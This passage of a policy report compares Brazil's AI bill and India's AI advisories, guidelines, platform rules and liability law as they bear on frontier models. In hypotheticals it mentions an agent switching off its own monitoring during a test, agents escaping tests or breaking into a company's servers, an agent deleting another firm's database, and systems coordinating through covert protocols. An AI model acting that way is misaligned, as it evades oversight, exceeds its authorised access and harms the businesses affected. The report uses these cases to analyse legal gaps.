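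The bill's procedure may also miss the risk of misuse. Article 29 requires the developer to consider the "reasonably expected" purposes of use, which would not normally include making a weapon. Article 30 uses the broader phrase "reasonably foreseeable risks", which should include misuse, but it applies only to models with systemic risk, and the developer makes the first judgement about whether its model has that risk. A company could consider writing, coding and customer service under Article 29, find no systemic risk and never apply the broader test in Article 30.

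Loss of control fits even less well. The term refers to AI systems that act outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. Nobody uses a model for this purpose, and the early signs may not affect anybody's rights. For example, an agent that switches off its own monitoring during a test has not violated a fundamental right at that moment, but a safety engineer would want to know about it.

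The bill also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real conditions (Article 1). Dangerous behaviour may appear during that period. If the hacking agent from the earlier example breaks into the distribution company in Curitiba, the developer would argue that it owed no report under the bill because it had planned an isolated test. The company would answer that a test connected to the internet takes place in real conditions, whatever the developer had planned. The company's argument is persuasive, but Article 1 does not define "real conditions".

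Regulators could close part of the gap without a new law. Article 15 lets them consider "systemic" harm, "such as to cybersecurity", when they add high-risk uses. The bill also lets developers follow codes of good practice and lets the ANPD approve codes of conduct for general-purpose systems. An approved code could include the four European risks, and a developer that already tests for them in Europe would mainly need to hand over the same documents. The exemption for testing would be harder to fix without a new law, because a regulation cannot override the statute.

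### Incident reports, the ANPD and fines

Article 42 requires companies to report serious security incidents, including those that endanger life, interrupt critical infrastructure, seriously damage property or the environment, or gravely violate fundamental rights. The regulator can then order measures to reverse or limit the harm. The article sets no deadline for reporting, and companies have no duty to report until the regulator for their sector sets one and decides which incidents count as serious.

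The bill divides supervision among existing agencies through a National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA, in its Portuguese initials). A health regulator would handle medical AI, for example, and the Central Bank would handle AI in banking. The ANPD would coordinate the system, issue general rules and regulate any activity that has no regulator of its own. General-purpose chatbots belong to no one sector, so the ANPD, a small agency, would probably supervise the frontier developers.

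A companion bill from the government would create the SIA separately, as Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) notes in an opinion piece critical of the framework. The Constitution lets only the president propose laws that create federal executive bodies, and Bill 2338 came from a senator. A company fined under it might therefore argue that the system that fined it was invalid, and the companion bill weakens that argument.

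The Senate text is unclear about the maximum fine, which the press usually reports as 50 million reais or 2 per cent of revenue. Article 50 limits a fine to a total of 50 million reais per violation, then awkwardly adds "or" up to 2 per cent of the group's gross revenue in Brazil. The data protection law has similar wording, and there 50 million is the ceiling and the percentage applies below it. If a court read the AI bill the same way, a company with Brazilian revenue of 10 billion reais would pay at most 50 million per violation. If 2 per cent is a true alternative, the same company could pay 200 million. The words "limited, in total" favour the lower figure.

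A fine of 50 million reais, about 9 million US dollars, would matter little to a frontier developer. The European Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But Article 50 of the Brazilian bill also lets regulators suspend an AI system, temporarily or permanently, and act before a case ends if they fear irreparable harm. Developers would probably worry more about losing the Brazilian market than about the fine, though regulators may find it hard to suspend a model that thousands of local businesses depend on.

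None of these duties requires a foreign developer to appoint a representative in Brazil. The Supreme Court's platform ruling may already require chatbot providers to have one, but it is less clear whether the ruling covers a developer that only sells Brazilian businesses access to its model.

### The two liability texts

The jurists tied liability to the bill's risk categories, while the Senate left it mostly to the codes:

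| Situation | Jurists' draft | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to a consumer | Consumer code | Consumer code (Article 35) |
| Other harm from a high-risk or banned system | Strict liability, each company for its share of the damage | Civil Code and special laws; the judge considers the system's autonomy and risk and the type of company (Article 36) |
| Other harm from any other system | Presumed fault | Same rule as for high-risk systems (Article 36) |
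| Burden of proof | Defendant must disprove fault if the system is not high-risk | Judge must reverse the burden if the victim is in a weak position or the system makes proof too difficult (Article 37) |
| Defences | Company did not circulate, use or profit from the system; harm was solely the victim's or a third party's doing, or came from an outside event beyond its control | Those in the codes |

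Article 38 keeps companies liable for damage they cause while testing AI under a regulator's supervision. Article 39 leaves other liability laws in force.

Caitlin Mulholland (2026), a professor of civil law in Rio de Janeiro, calls the change a step back for victims and for prevention. The articles do not support this for consumers, because both texts send consumer claims to the consumer code. The patient in Recife would be in about the same position under either text. He might do slightly better under the Senate text, because Article 37 requires a judge to reverse the burden of proof once its conditions are met, while the consumer code only allows it.

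Her criticism is much stronger for people harmed outside a consumer relationship. Suppose a firm screens job applications with an AI tool, and the tool rejects a woman because she took two years off to raise a child. She is not a consumer, but hiring is a high-risk use, so under the jurists' draft the firm and the tool's supplier would each pay for their share of the harm, however careful they had been. Under the Senate text she would rely on the Civil Code. Its rule on dangerous activities is unlikely to help her, because sorting CVs isn't dangerous in the way that guarding cash is. Article 37 would probably make the firm prove that it was careful, but the firm could do so by showing that it had tested the tool for bias and followed the rules for high-risk systems, and she would then get no compensation.

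A firm that pays for harm every time has more reason to prevent it than a firm that pays only when it is careless. The second firm has reason to meet the standard of care, but little reason to exceed it or to ask whether it should use the tool at all. The difference is smaller in practice because, under the Senate text, firms must keep test records to win a case, which is more than many of them do today.

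For agents, however, the Senate text could treat the victim better than the jurists' draft would have. Suppose a company sells an agent that manages stock for shops, and the agent deletes the order database of a wholesaler that never bought it. If the wholesaler does not count as a consumer, the draft would only presume the company's fault, because stock management is not on the high-risk list. Under Article 36 of the Senate text, the judge must consider how autonomous the agent was. An agent that acts on other companies' computers without supervision could plausibly fall under the Civil Code's strict liability rule for risky activities, but the wholesaler would benefit only if the court accepted that argument.

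The main defect of Article 36 is its uncertain effect. It requires judges to consider autonomy and risk, "unless the law provides otherwise", but does not specify what should follow from them. One judge could read it as permission to impose strict liability for any highly autonomous system, while another could treat it only as guidance on applying the Civil Code. Companies and victims would probably wait years for the Superior Court of Justice to settle the question.

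A company can face joint strict liability in consumer cases under the consumer code of 1990, whether or not the Chamber passes the AI bill. Some industry critics say the bill itself imposes joint strict liability, but Articles 35 to 39 contain no such rule. The jurists' draft did not go that far either, since it made each company pay only for its share outside consumer cases. The critics would have a stronger case against Article 37, which does add a burden in disputes between businesses. Not all industry groups oppose legislation. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, complains that the absence of a specific AI law creates legal uncertainty.

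Gustavo Tepedino and Rodrigo da Guia Silva, two civil lawyers, argued in 2019 that existing liability law could cope with AI and that lawmakers should not rush to write special rules. The Senate largely took this view. The consumer code supports their argument, because its rules on defects, bystanders and supply chains already fit most injuries from a chatbot. The job applicant's case is the best evidence against it, because courts can decide her case under the codes but may leave her to bear a loss that a company chose to risk.

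Neither text requires a frontier developer to carry insurance or pay into a fund, so victims of a catastrophe whose damages exceeded the company's assets would not be fully compensated under any liability rule. The safety rules therefore matter much more in these cases than whether liability is strict, but they are weakest on catastrophes.

The safety rules could still affect lawsuits. Articles 35 and 36 apply the codes without displacing the rest of the bill, and a developer that skipped the tests in Article 30 would struggle to persuade a judge that it had been careful. Victims might also get better evidence, because the bill requires companies to write documents that a court could order them to produce. If the exemption for testing applied, the distribution company in Curitiba would lose the mandatory reversal of the burden of proof in Article 37 and would have to rely on the judge's general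 power to shift it.

### Progress in the Chamber of Deputies

A special committee of the Chamber held 12 public hearings on the bill between 20 May and 30 September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025). The rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, then had to produce a new version. On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's speaker, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro had not finished and Motta wanted an agreement with the Senate first, as O Dia's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026) reports. That agreement matters because, under the Constitution, a bill that started in the Senate returns there if the Chamber amends it, and the Senate can then reject the Chamber's changes.

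In July Congress postponed the vote until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) describes the result as legal limbo. By 1 October the Chamber had attached 37 other proposals to the bill, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The rapporteur can borrow ideas from these proposals but also has more deputies to satisfy.

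The bill also contains a disputed copyright rule that has little to do with safety. Article 65 requires companies that train AI on protected works to pay the authors, which could easily cost a frontier developer more than the safety rules. *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) examines this duty from the point of view of news publishers. Foreign pressure complicates the bill further, since the United States has made Brazil's digital rules an issue in trade disputes.

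Meanwhile, in June 2026, the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a separate consumer-rights bill. It would make companies tell consumers when they use AI, let people have a human review automated decisions and have their data deleted, and require audits for discrimination (TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026)). *Brazil Advances AI Consumer Protection Rules With Real Teeth* (Mann, 2026) presents this as a substantial step, but it was only a committee vote, and much of the bill overlaps with the rights in Bill 2338. The bill covers how companies treat their customers and would do little about a model that helps with a cyberattack.

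On 19 November the government named AI regulation among its priorities for the end of the year, and the bill was still awaiting a Chamber vote (Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula prioriza regulação da IA e cotas no streaming* (2026)). Hugo Motta announced a push to speed up votes on 2 December. It was expected to benefit bills on the budget and the regulation of large technology companies (Jornal de Brasília's *Hugo Motta anuncia esforço para acelerar votações na Câmara* (2026)). That week the Chamber passed a separate technology bill, on competition in digital markets, which now goes to the Senate (Vilanova (2026), in *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*).

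If the Chamber does not approve the AI bill before the year-end recess, the bill will go to the deputies who take office in February 2027. The Chamber shelves many unfinished bills when a legislature ends, but its rules exempt those that came from the Senate. The new deputies could continue Ribeiro's work or start again with another rapporteur, and any amendments they made would still have to go back to the Senate.

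## India's AI advisories, guidelines and platform rules

India has no general AI law either. Its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) has instead sent advisories to companies, published voluntary guidelines and extended its rules for online platforms to AI-generated media. It started work on a law in the summer of 2026 but had not published the consultation paper by early December.

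### The permission advisory of March 2024

In April 2023 the government told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Around the same time, the IT ministry (MeitY) published a blueprint for a Digital India Act that mentioned regulating high-risk AI. Almost a year passed without further action. In February 2024, a journalist asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies that way. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior IT minister, publicly accused Google of breaking Indian law, weeks before a general election. *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (Internet Governance Project, 2024) links Gemini's answer to the advisory that MeitY sent to platforms on 1 March.

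In the 2024 advisory *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000*, MeitY told platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to Indian users. It also told them to label the output as possibly wrong, prevent bias and threats to elections, and mark synthetic text, images and sound that could mislead people. MeitY demanded immediate compliance and a status report within 15 days, and warned of prosecution.

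The ministry did not define "unreliable" or explain how to apply for permission, what test a model had to pass or how long a decision would take. Every language model sometimes gives wrong answers, so read literally, the requirement covered the leading American models as well as a student's prototype. Many start-ups objected, and Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, called the advisory a rushed foray into regulation.

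Ministers narrowed the advisory within days. Chandrasekhar said that only large platforms needed permission, not start-ups, as the law firm Fox Mandal notes. He also called the process an insurance policy for platforms against consumer lawsuits, although the advisory gave approved companies no immunity from them. His senior colleague, Ashwini Vaishnaw, described the text as guidance on testing products before launch, not a regulatory framework, according to Mondaq's *AI in the spotlight*.

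On 15 March MeitY replaced the advisory. Saraf and Partners' *Advisory on AI usage by platforms and intermediaries* compares the two versions, and LatestLY's *Govt removes permit requirement for untested AI models* quotes the new wording on metadata. The main changes were:

| Subject | 1 March | 15 March |
|---|---|---|
| Untested or unreliable models | Government permission and a label | Label only |
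| Warning users about errors | Pop-up suggested | Pop-up or an equivalent method |
| Unlawful content | Content that breaks the IT Act or its rules | Also content that breaks other laws |
| Synthetic media | Label or permanent metadata | The same, and metadata must also identify a user who alters the content |
| Status report | Within 15 days | Dropped |

Mondaq's *Navigating MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models* claims that the permission requirement remained in force for eight large platforms. This seems to be a mistake, since according to the other accounts, MeitY removed it.

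Karthik Nachiappan, a researcher in Singapore, argues in *India's Nimble AI Approach* (2024) that the withdrawal was a good sign because it showed how quickly the government could adapt. Two weeks is fast for a ministry to correct a mistake, but a company that planned to launch a model in early March could not know whether the launch was lawful. A short consultation would have exposed the problem before anyone had to comply.

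### The legal force of an advisory

Section 79 of the Information Technology Act of 2000 gives *intermediaries* a safe harbour. An intermediary is a company that receives, stores or transmits information for others, such as a telecoms operator, a search engine or a social network. It is not liable for other people's content if it keeps to a passive role and observes "due diligence". The government used its rule-making power under Section 87 to define this diligence in the IT Rules of 2021, and a platform that breaks them loses its safe harbour.

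The digital rights group SFLC.in notes that the government must put rules made under the IT Act before Parliament for 30 days. Advisories do not go through this process, and IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* explains that they are not binding rules under Indian law. MeitY presented both 2024 advisories as reminders of duties that companies already had. That was reasonable for the passages on unlawful content, which the IT Rules cover, but the Rules did not mention permission for AI models. A company would have had a strong case against the permission requirement in court.

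According to ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026), no rule tied compliance with advisories to the safe harbour, so platforms could contest or delay acting on an advisory without consequence. The law firm King Stubb & Kasiva explains that platforms complied anyway to manage risk. If a platform later had to defend its safe harbour, a prosecutor could cite an ignored advisory as evidence of poor diligence. The 2021 Rules also require large social networks to appoint a compliance officer who lives in India and can be personally liable. A frontier developer without a social network has no such officer, so an advisory puts less pressure on OpenAI than on Meta.

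### The Guidelines of November 2025

MeitY released its main statement of AI policy on 5 November 2025, according to SCC Online's *MeitY launches India's AI Governance Guidance* (2025). A committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, wrote it after the ministry had received more than 2,500 comments on an earlier draft. MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) adapts seven principles, or *sutras*, from a report for the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank:

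- trust as the foundation
- people first
- innovation over restraint
- fairness and equity
- accountability
- understandable by design
- safety, resilience and sustainability

The document contains no principle called "Do No Harm", although SCC Online lists it as one of the seven principles. "Innovation over restraint" means that, other things being equal, regulators should prefer responsible innovation to caution.

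The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", because existing laws already covered many of the risks. For example, the IT Act and the criminal code apply to deepfakes that impersonate people, and the data protection law governs the use of personal data in training. The committee still wanted a review to find gaps. One example it gave was India's ban on using scans to learn the sex of a foetus, which is meant to stop sex-selective abortion. The ban may need an amendment to cover AI models that read radiology images, because they could also reveal the sex.

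On liability, the committee recommended a graded system in which a company's responsibility depends on its function, the level of risk and how much care it took. Under Brazil's consumer code, by contrast, care does not reduce what the supplier owes. If the arthritis patient with the wrong methotrexate dose lived in Pune, a graded system could assign a smaller share of the responsibility to a developer that had tested its model thoroughly, and it is unclear who would bear the rest.

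The committee's examples of graded obligations are transparency reports, audits, content removal and complaint handling, and it cites the central bank committee's "tolerant" approach to a financial company's first error. These would affect how a regulator treats a company, so the committee may not have been thinking of compensation. A victim's claim for money still falls under India's consumer and tort law, which the Guidelines do not change.

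### Incident reports, loss of control and the Safety Institute

The Guidelines call for a national database of AI incidents, fed by smaller databases run by regulators and other bodies. Companies, public bodies and individuals could report to it confidentially and without fear of penalties. Brazil's bill, by contrast, would require companies to report serious incidents. The Indian approach may produce more reports of minor errors, because companies risk little by reporting them. It is weaker for the worst incidents, because a developer whose model has done something alarming has strong reasons not to report it.

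The document also defines an incident in two ways. The main text uses a definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which requires actual harm such as an injury or damage to property. The glossary's definition includes unpredictable behaviour that could cause harm. If an AI agent escaped from a test and a developer stopped it before it damaged anything, this would be an incident only under the glossary's definition. Safety researchers can learn a lot from such near misses, so the database should use the broader definition.

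The committee named loss of control over AI as one of six categories of risk, which Brazil's bill does not do. It raised the possibility of advanced systems coordinating through covert protocols. It did not mention biological or chemical weapons in the six categories. Its remedies include human approval at critical decision points, circuit breakers for systems too fast to supervise, regular testing and audit trails. The Guidelines have no legal force, so developers do not have to adopt these measures.

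The committee proposed three bodies to run the system:

- an AI Governance Group of ministries and regulators, chaired by the government's principal scientific adviser
- a Technology and Policy Expert Committee to advise the group
- the AI Safety Institute, already part of the government's IndiaAI Mission, to test systems, draft standards and represent India abroad

According to Nadkarni (2026) in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, the government set up the first body in April 2026 as the AI Governance and Economic Group, which the expert committee supports.

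The Guidelines give the Safety Institute no power to demand access to a model, delay its release or fine its developer. Enforcement stays with regulators such as the Reserve Bank. Nadkarni reports that the IndiaAI Mission's safety programme supports 13 projects on subjects such as bias, privacy, deepfake detection and risk assessment. This work matters for systems used in Indian hospitals and banks, but most of it is different from testing whether a frontier model can help someone break into a power grid.

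### The argument over light rules

The committee's case for light rules is partly economic. It expected AI to raise productivity and bring services to people in their own languages, including by voice, and worried that heavy compliance requirements would hold back a young industry. It also admitted that regulators had limited capacity and that no single agency was responsible for new technologies. Voluntary measures could generate evidence, and the government could make some of them mandatory later. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary from the government's press office, lists favoring innovation over restraint among its key points.

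The Federal's *India's AI governance guidelines promise ambitious vision, but uneven road ahead* argues that the regulatory problems are too big to ignore if large private companies dominate AI. The Guidelines are open to this objection because the incentives they offer for good behaviour are government certificates, technical help, access to regulatory test schemes and venture capital. These might appeal to an Indian start-up, but a frontier developer in San Francisco does not need them.

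The committee's reliance on evidence of past harm is a more serious weakness. It wanted an Indian risk framework based on "empirical evidence of harm", and it asked regulators to prioritize real and present harm or threats to life. This approach is sensible for deepfakes, which have already harmed many people, but it works badly for a rare catastrophe because the evidence would arrive only after the damage was done.

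### Labels and deadlines for synthetic media

MeitY was much less patient with deepfakes. It amended the IT Rules on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect on 20 February (Bar and Bench, *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI generated content*, 2026). Unlike the advisories, the amendment rests on the government's rule-making power in section 87 (Chambers and Partners, *Government notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026*, 2026). MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026) corrects some references to criminal statutes in the official text.

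The amendment covers "synthetically generated information", meaning sound, images or video created or altered with AI or other software so that they seem real. The definition excludes routine editing and good-faith educational or design work. It also excludes plain text, which the 2024 advisories had included. A chatbot's written advice about methotrexate needs no label under the amendment, but a fake video of a doctor giving the same advice does.

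Lawful synthetic media must carry a prominent label and, where feasible, permanent metadata that helps trace them. The ministry dropped a requirement in the October 2025 draft that the label cover 10 per cent of the image. It later proposed that labels stay visible throughout a video, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026).

The amendment also shortened the time platforms have to act:

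| Trigger | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Court or government order to remove unlawful content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Complaint about nudity or impersonation | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| General complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

These limits apply to all unlawful content, whether or not AI made it. Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, set out the first two in Parliament in August, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026) gives the third, but wrongly describes the changes as proposals.

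Singh warns that platforms with so little time will rely on automated removal and take down lawful satire and political comment. The risk is real, because a platform usually loses nothing by removing a lawful post but may lose its safe harbour by missing the deadline. Without the safe harbour, a court can treat the platform like any other defendant, but the claimant must still prove that the content broke the law.

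The duties also apply to companies that offer tools for making synthetic media, according to DSCI's *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026), a note from a data security industry body. For these companies, the takedown deadline matters less than the duty to use technical safeguards against illegal output, described in LatestLaws' *Rules to regulate AI generated content notified*. The forbidden material includes child sexual abuse, intimate images made without consent, forged documents and content about making explosives or weapons. This is the closest Indian law comes to a safety rule for generative models, but it governs what a video or image shows, so a model that explains in text how to build a bomb falls outside it.

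### Section 79 and a model's own answers

A chatbot company could also claim the safe harbour by arguing that it is an intermediary, because it receives the user's question, processes it and sends back a result at the user's request. The definition of an intermediary covers anyone who provides "any service" with respect to another person's electronic record.

But section 79 protects an intermediary only from liability for third-party content, and only if it does not select or modify what it transmits. As in Brazil, an answer that a model composed is hardly third-party content. The drafting committee similarly found that the immunity would apparently not cover many systems that generate or modify content, and it recommended amending the IT Act to settle the matter. In 2023 the Delhi High Court had already held that Google could not rely on section 79 if its sale of advertising keywords infringed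 trademarks, because Google took an active part in that business.

The government has not said definitively whether chatbots qualify for the safe harbour. When Manish Tewari, a member of Parliament, asked in the summer of 2026, Prasada replied that it depends on the service and on what the AI system does, Nadkarni reports. His answer is right for some mixed services. A social network that hosts a deepfake made elsewhere can rely on section 79 if it removes the video in time, but it has a much weaker claim if its own chatbot made the video. The question of whether section 79 covers a platform's own chatbot arose when the government sent X a notice over Grok in January 2026.

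The ministry has added to the uncertainty. It treats companies that offer AI tools as intermediaries so that it can impose duties on them, but the penalty for breaching those duties is the loss of an immunity that the companies probably never had. A developer could also cite this approach in its defence to argue that a company with an intermediary's duties must have an intermediary's immunity. The argument should fail, since the Act sets the conditions for immunity and a rule cannot relax them. But it could add years to an injured person's lawsuit, and a one-line amendment to the Act would prevent this.

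### The plan to make advisories binding

On 30 March 2026 MeitY published a draft amendment to close the gap that had weakened its advisories. Under the proposed rule 3(4), an intermediary would have to comply with the ministry's clarifications, advisories, directions, codes of practice and guidelines to keep its safe harbour. In its notice, which TaxGuru (2026) reproduces, the ministry says the change is meant to improve legal certainty and accountability.

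If this rule had existed in March 2024, a platform that launched an "unreliable" model without permission could have lost its protection for everything its users posted. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the IT Act gives the ministry no power to issue such binding instruments, ThePrint reported. SFLC.in added that these instruments would escape scrutiny by Parliament. Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026) criticised the draft as a threat to free speech. These objections are strong. A legal challenge can eventually remove a bad advisory, but few platforms would risk their safe harbour while waiting for a ruling.

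In August 2026 the ministry was considering whether to bring this rule into force separately from the rest of the draft, an official told Hindustan Times (*MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*, 2026).

MeitY already uses section 79 to delay products. After WhatsApp announced optional usernames on 29 June 2026, the ministry gave it three days to explain why the feature should not lead to action under section 79 and the IT Rules. It also asked WhatsApp to hold the Indian launch until consultations ended, because it feared criminals would use the feature to impersonate people. Nadkarni notes the episode raised questions about whether the safe harbour had become a way to approve products before launch. MeitY had sought the same power over AI models in its 2024 advisory.

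### Frontier models and the promised AI law

In June 2026 the government began to move away from the position it had taken in the Guidelines. On 11 June Vaishnaw said that India needed a new AI law because the world had changed since the IT Act of 2000. S. Krishnan, the ministry's top official, who had signed the foreword to the Guidelines eight months earlier, agreed in early July that the time had probably come, and on 9 July he said that drafting would begin.

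More capable models seem to be part of the reason. IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) reports Krishnan's point that the United States, which had been the loudest opponent of AI regulation, was now restricting access to some frontier models. He wanted guardrails that were binding on AI platforms but did not stifle innovation.

The Reserve Bank acted first. In early June it told banks and other financial companies to complete board-approved assessments by 30 June of how well prepared they were for cyberattacks that use frontier AI. One of its deputy governors confirmed that the government was discussing "Mythos-class" models, a reference to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is very good at hacking (Nadkarni (2026), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*). On 24 June the Reserve Bank published draft guidance on managing the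 risks of AI models, including those that banks buy from other companies. If the Reserve Bank adopts it, frontier developers may have to answer many more questions from Indian customers about how they test their models, but the legal duty falls on the banks as deployers.

Since 2022, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has also required companies to report cyber incidents within six hours. If a developer's agent broke into a distributor's server in Chennai, as in the Curitiba example, the distributor would have to report it. CERT-In might learn of the break-in but not that an AI agent was responsible, and the Guidelines would not require the developer to tell anyone.

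India's other step on frontier models was a set of voluntary Frontier Commitments, which the government unveiled at the New Delhi summit in February, according to MLex's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier Commitments at AI summit* (2026).

On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, with safety as its most important subject. He argued that legislation alone could not govern AI and that India needed a "techno-legal solution", meaning technical controls combined with legal rules (IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026)). In the same speech he said industry had the primary responsibility for dealing with AI's risks. On 23 October he said those risks now justified a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

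The ministry did not publish the consultation paper on time. Hindustan Times reported on 6 December 2026 that the ministry blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI, amid global concern about AI and encryption (*MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*). New capabilities are a good reason to rewrite the paper, but they will keep arriving and could delay it again. After the consultation, the ministry must still write a bill and take it through Parliament, so a binding Indian law on frontier models is unlikely before late 2027.

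## Product and absolute liability in India

Until India passes an AI law, people harmed by AI must rely on general compensation law. A paying customer can claim compensation under the Consumer Protection Act of 2019. Other victims must prove negligence in a civil court, or persuade a judge that running an advanced model is a hazardous activity and that absolute liability applies.

### Free and paid chatbots

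India's *Consumer Protection Act, 2019* protects people who buy goods or hire services for payment. Someone who uses a service with the buyer's approval also counts as a consumer, so a woman can claim over advice from a chatbot her husband pays for. Bystanders and businesses that buy for a commercial purpose do not count, but self-employed people earning a living do.

The Act defines a product as an article, substance or raw material in a "gaseous, liquid, or solid state" that a seller can deliver. That covers an insulin pump with software inside it, but probably not a model running on a remote server. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that standard software on disks counted as goods for sales tax. This helps a claimant a little, but a chatbot's user does not take delivery of the software.

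A chatbot is more clearly a service. The definition covers services "of any description", including the supply of news or other information, but excludes those rendered free of charge. This exclusion matters for AI because many of ChatGPT's millions of Indian users do not pay, according to a Delhi judge quoted in Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*.

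A free user could argue that they pay with their data or attention, but the Act does not mention that kind of payment. The Supreme Court's 1995 ruling on doctors, *Indian Medical Association v. V.P. Shantha*, supports a better argument. The court held that consumer law does not cover a hospital that treats everybody free, but that a hospital that charges some patients owes the same duties to those it treats free, because the paying patients fund the free treatment. Many chatbot companies also charge some users and serve the rest free. The company would reply that investors pay for its free version, and that the court was worried about poor patients receiving worse care. The user has the stronger case, but Indian courts do not seem to have settled the point for online services.

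### Manufacturers, service providers and sellers

Sections 82 to 87, which Vidhi Judicial's *Sec 82 to 87 Chapter VI (Product Liability) The Consumer Protection Act* reproduces, allow claims for harm from a defective product against three kinds of company:

| Company | When it is liable |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer (section 84) | The product has a manufacturing or design defect, departs from its specifications, breaks an express warranty, or lacks adequate instructions or warnings |
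| Product service provider (section 85) | Its service was inadequate by the standard that law or contract requires, it was negligent or consciously withheld information, it gave inadequate warnings, or it broke a warranty |
| Seller that is not the manufacturer (section 86) | It substantially controlled the design, testing or labelling, modified the product in a way that caused the harm, broke its own warranty, was careless or failed to pass on warnings, or sold a product whose manufacturer is unknown or beyond the reach of Indian law |

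The manufacturer's liability is strict, since section 84 does not require negligence. But the Act defines a defect as a failure to meet a standard set by law, by contract or by the trader's own claims. India has hardly any legal standards for chatbots, so a claimant would depend heavily on what the company promised.

Section 86 is useful when the manufacturer is foreign. If an Indian firm sells a device containing an American model, and a court order against the American manufacturer could not be enforced, the Indian firm is liable instead. The rule resembles Europe's rule on importers and has the same gap for chatbots that people open in a browser.

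Under section 87, a seller is not liable if somebody had misused, altered or modified the product at the time of the harm, which would cover many jailbreaks. Manufacturers have no such general defence. Their defences apply mainly to claims about missing warnings, for example if the danger was obvious, if they warned the employer who bought the product for a workplace, or if they supplied a component and warned the company that bought it. Unlike the European Directive, section 87 does not excuse a manufacturer because science could not have revealed the defect.

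The harm must be death, injury, illness or damage to property other than the product itself. Mental distress counts if it accompanies such harm, but commercial loss does not. A shopkeeper whose AI agent orders 4,000 umbrellas by mistake therefore could not recover the loss under these sections.

### The methotrexate patient in Pune

If the arthritis patient in Pune pays 299 rupees a month for the health app that tells him to take methotrexate daily, he can complain to his home district's consumer commission, a specialised tribunal. An arbitration clause in the app's terms would not stop him, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that consumers can disregard such clauses.

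He would probably have to claim for a "deficiency" in the operator's service, because the product liability sections require a defective product and the app may not be one. Section 39 of the Act ties compensation for an ordinary service claim to the company's negligence, which makes the claim close to fault liability. He could win by showing that the operator never tested the app on common medicines. Deliberately withholding relevant information is also a deficiency, so internal records showing that the operator knew about dosing errors would help him greatly. The commission can add punitive damages.

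His claim against the Californian developer is weaker. He paid the operator, and the Act does not cover the operator's purchase of access to the model because it was for a commercial purpose. He would have to persuade the commission that the model is a component of a defective product. The developer could then avoid liability for missing warnings by showing that it had warned the operator about medical use. It would still have to answer a claim that the model's design was defective.

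If the app was free and the commission rejected the hospital argument, he would have no claim under the Act and would have to sue for negligence in a civil court. In Recife, he could hold both companies strictly liable whether or not he had paid.

The Act also created a Central Consumer Protection Authority, which can investigate and order a company to withdraw a dangerous service. This power is closer to a safety rule than to liability, and it could stop a bad medical chatbot from injuring more people. But the same definition of a service applies, so a company could challenge such an order if its chatbot was free for everyone.

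### Absolute liability after the oleum gas leak

Absolute liability avoids the payment problem because it protects anyone harmed by a hazardous activity. In December 1985, a year after the Bhopal disaster, oleum (a concentrated form of sulphuric acid) leaked as gas from a Shriram Food and Fertilisers plant in a crowded part of Delhi. M.C. Mehta, a lawyer, had already asked the Supreme Court to have the company's plants moved. According to ESCR-Net's *M.C. Mehta and Anr. v. Union of India & Ors*, the court first let the chlorine plant reopen on strict safety conditions, and later ruled on who should pay for such accidents.

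The ruling on liability dates from 20 December 1986, though lawyers often cite it as a 1987 case because the law reports published it that year. Legal Wires' *Case Study* (2022) quotes the ruling's central passage, which rules out every exception to *Rylands v. Fletcher*. Besides the three already mentioned, those exceptions include the victim's consent and statutory permission, so an enterprise cannot use a government licence as a defence.

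The Supreme Court of India gave two reasons for absolute liability. An enterprise that profits from a dangerous activity should treat the cost of accidents as an overhead, and only the enterprise has the resources to discover the dangers and warn people about them. The court also held that compensation should rise with the size and wealth of the enterprise. LegalFly's *M.C. Mehta v. Union of India (Oleum Gas Leak, 1987)* explains this as a way to deter wrongdoing. A payment that would ruin a small workshop might not change a large company's behaviour.

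The court awarded the gas victims nothing and left their claims to the ordinary courts. In 1991 a chief justice described the rule as a side remark that did not bind later judges. In 1996 the Supreme Court rejected that view and made several chemical companies pay to clean up Bichhri, a village in Rajasthan. According to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, the companies' plants also produced oleum.

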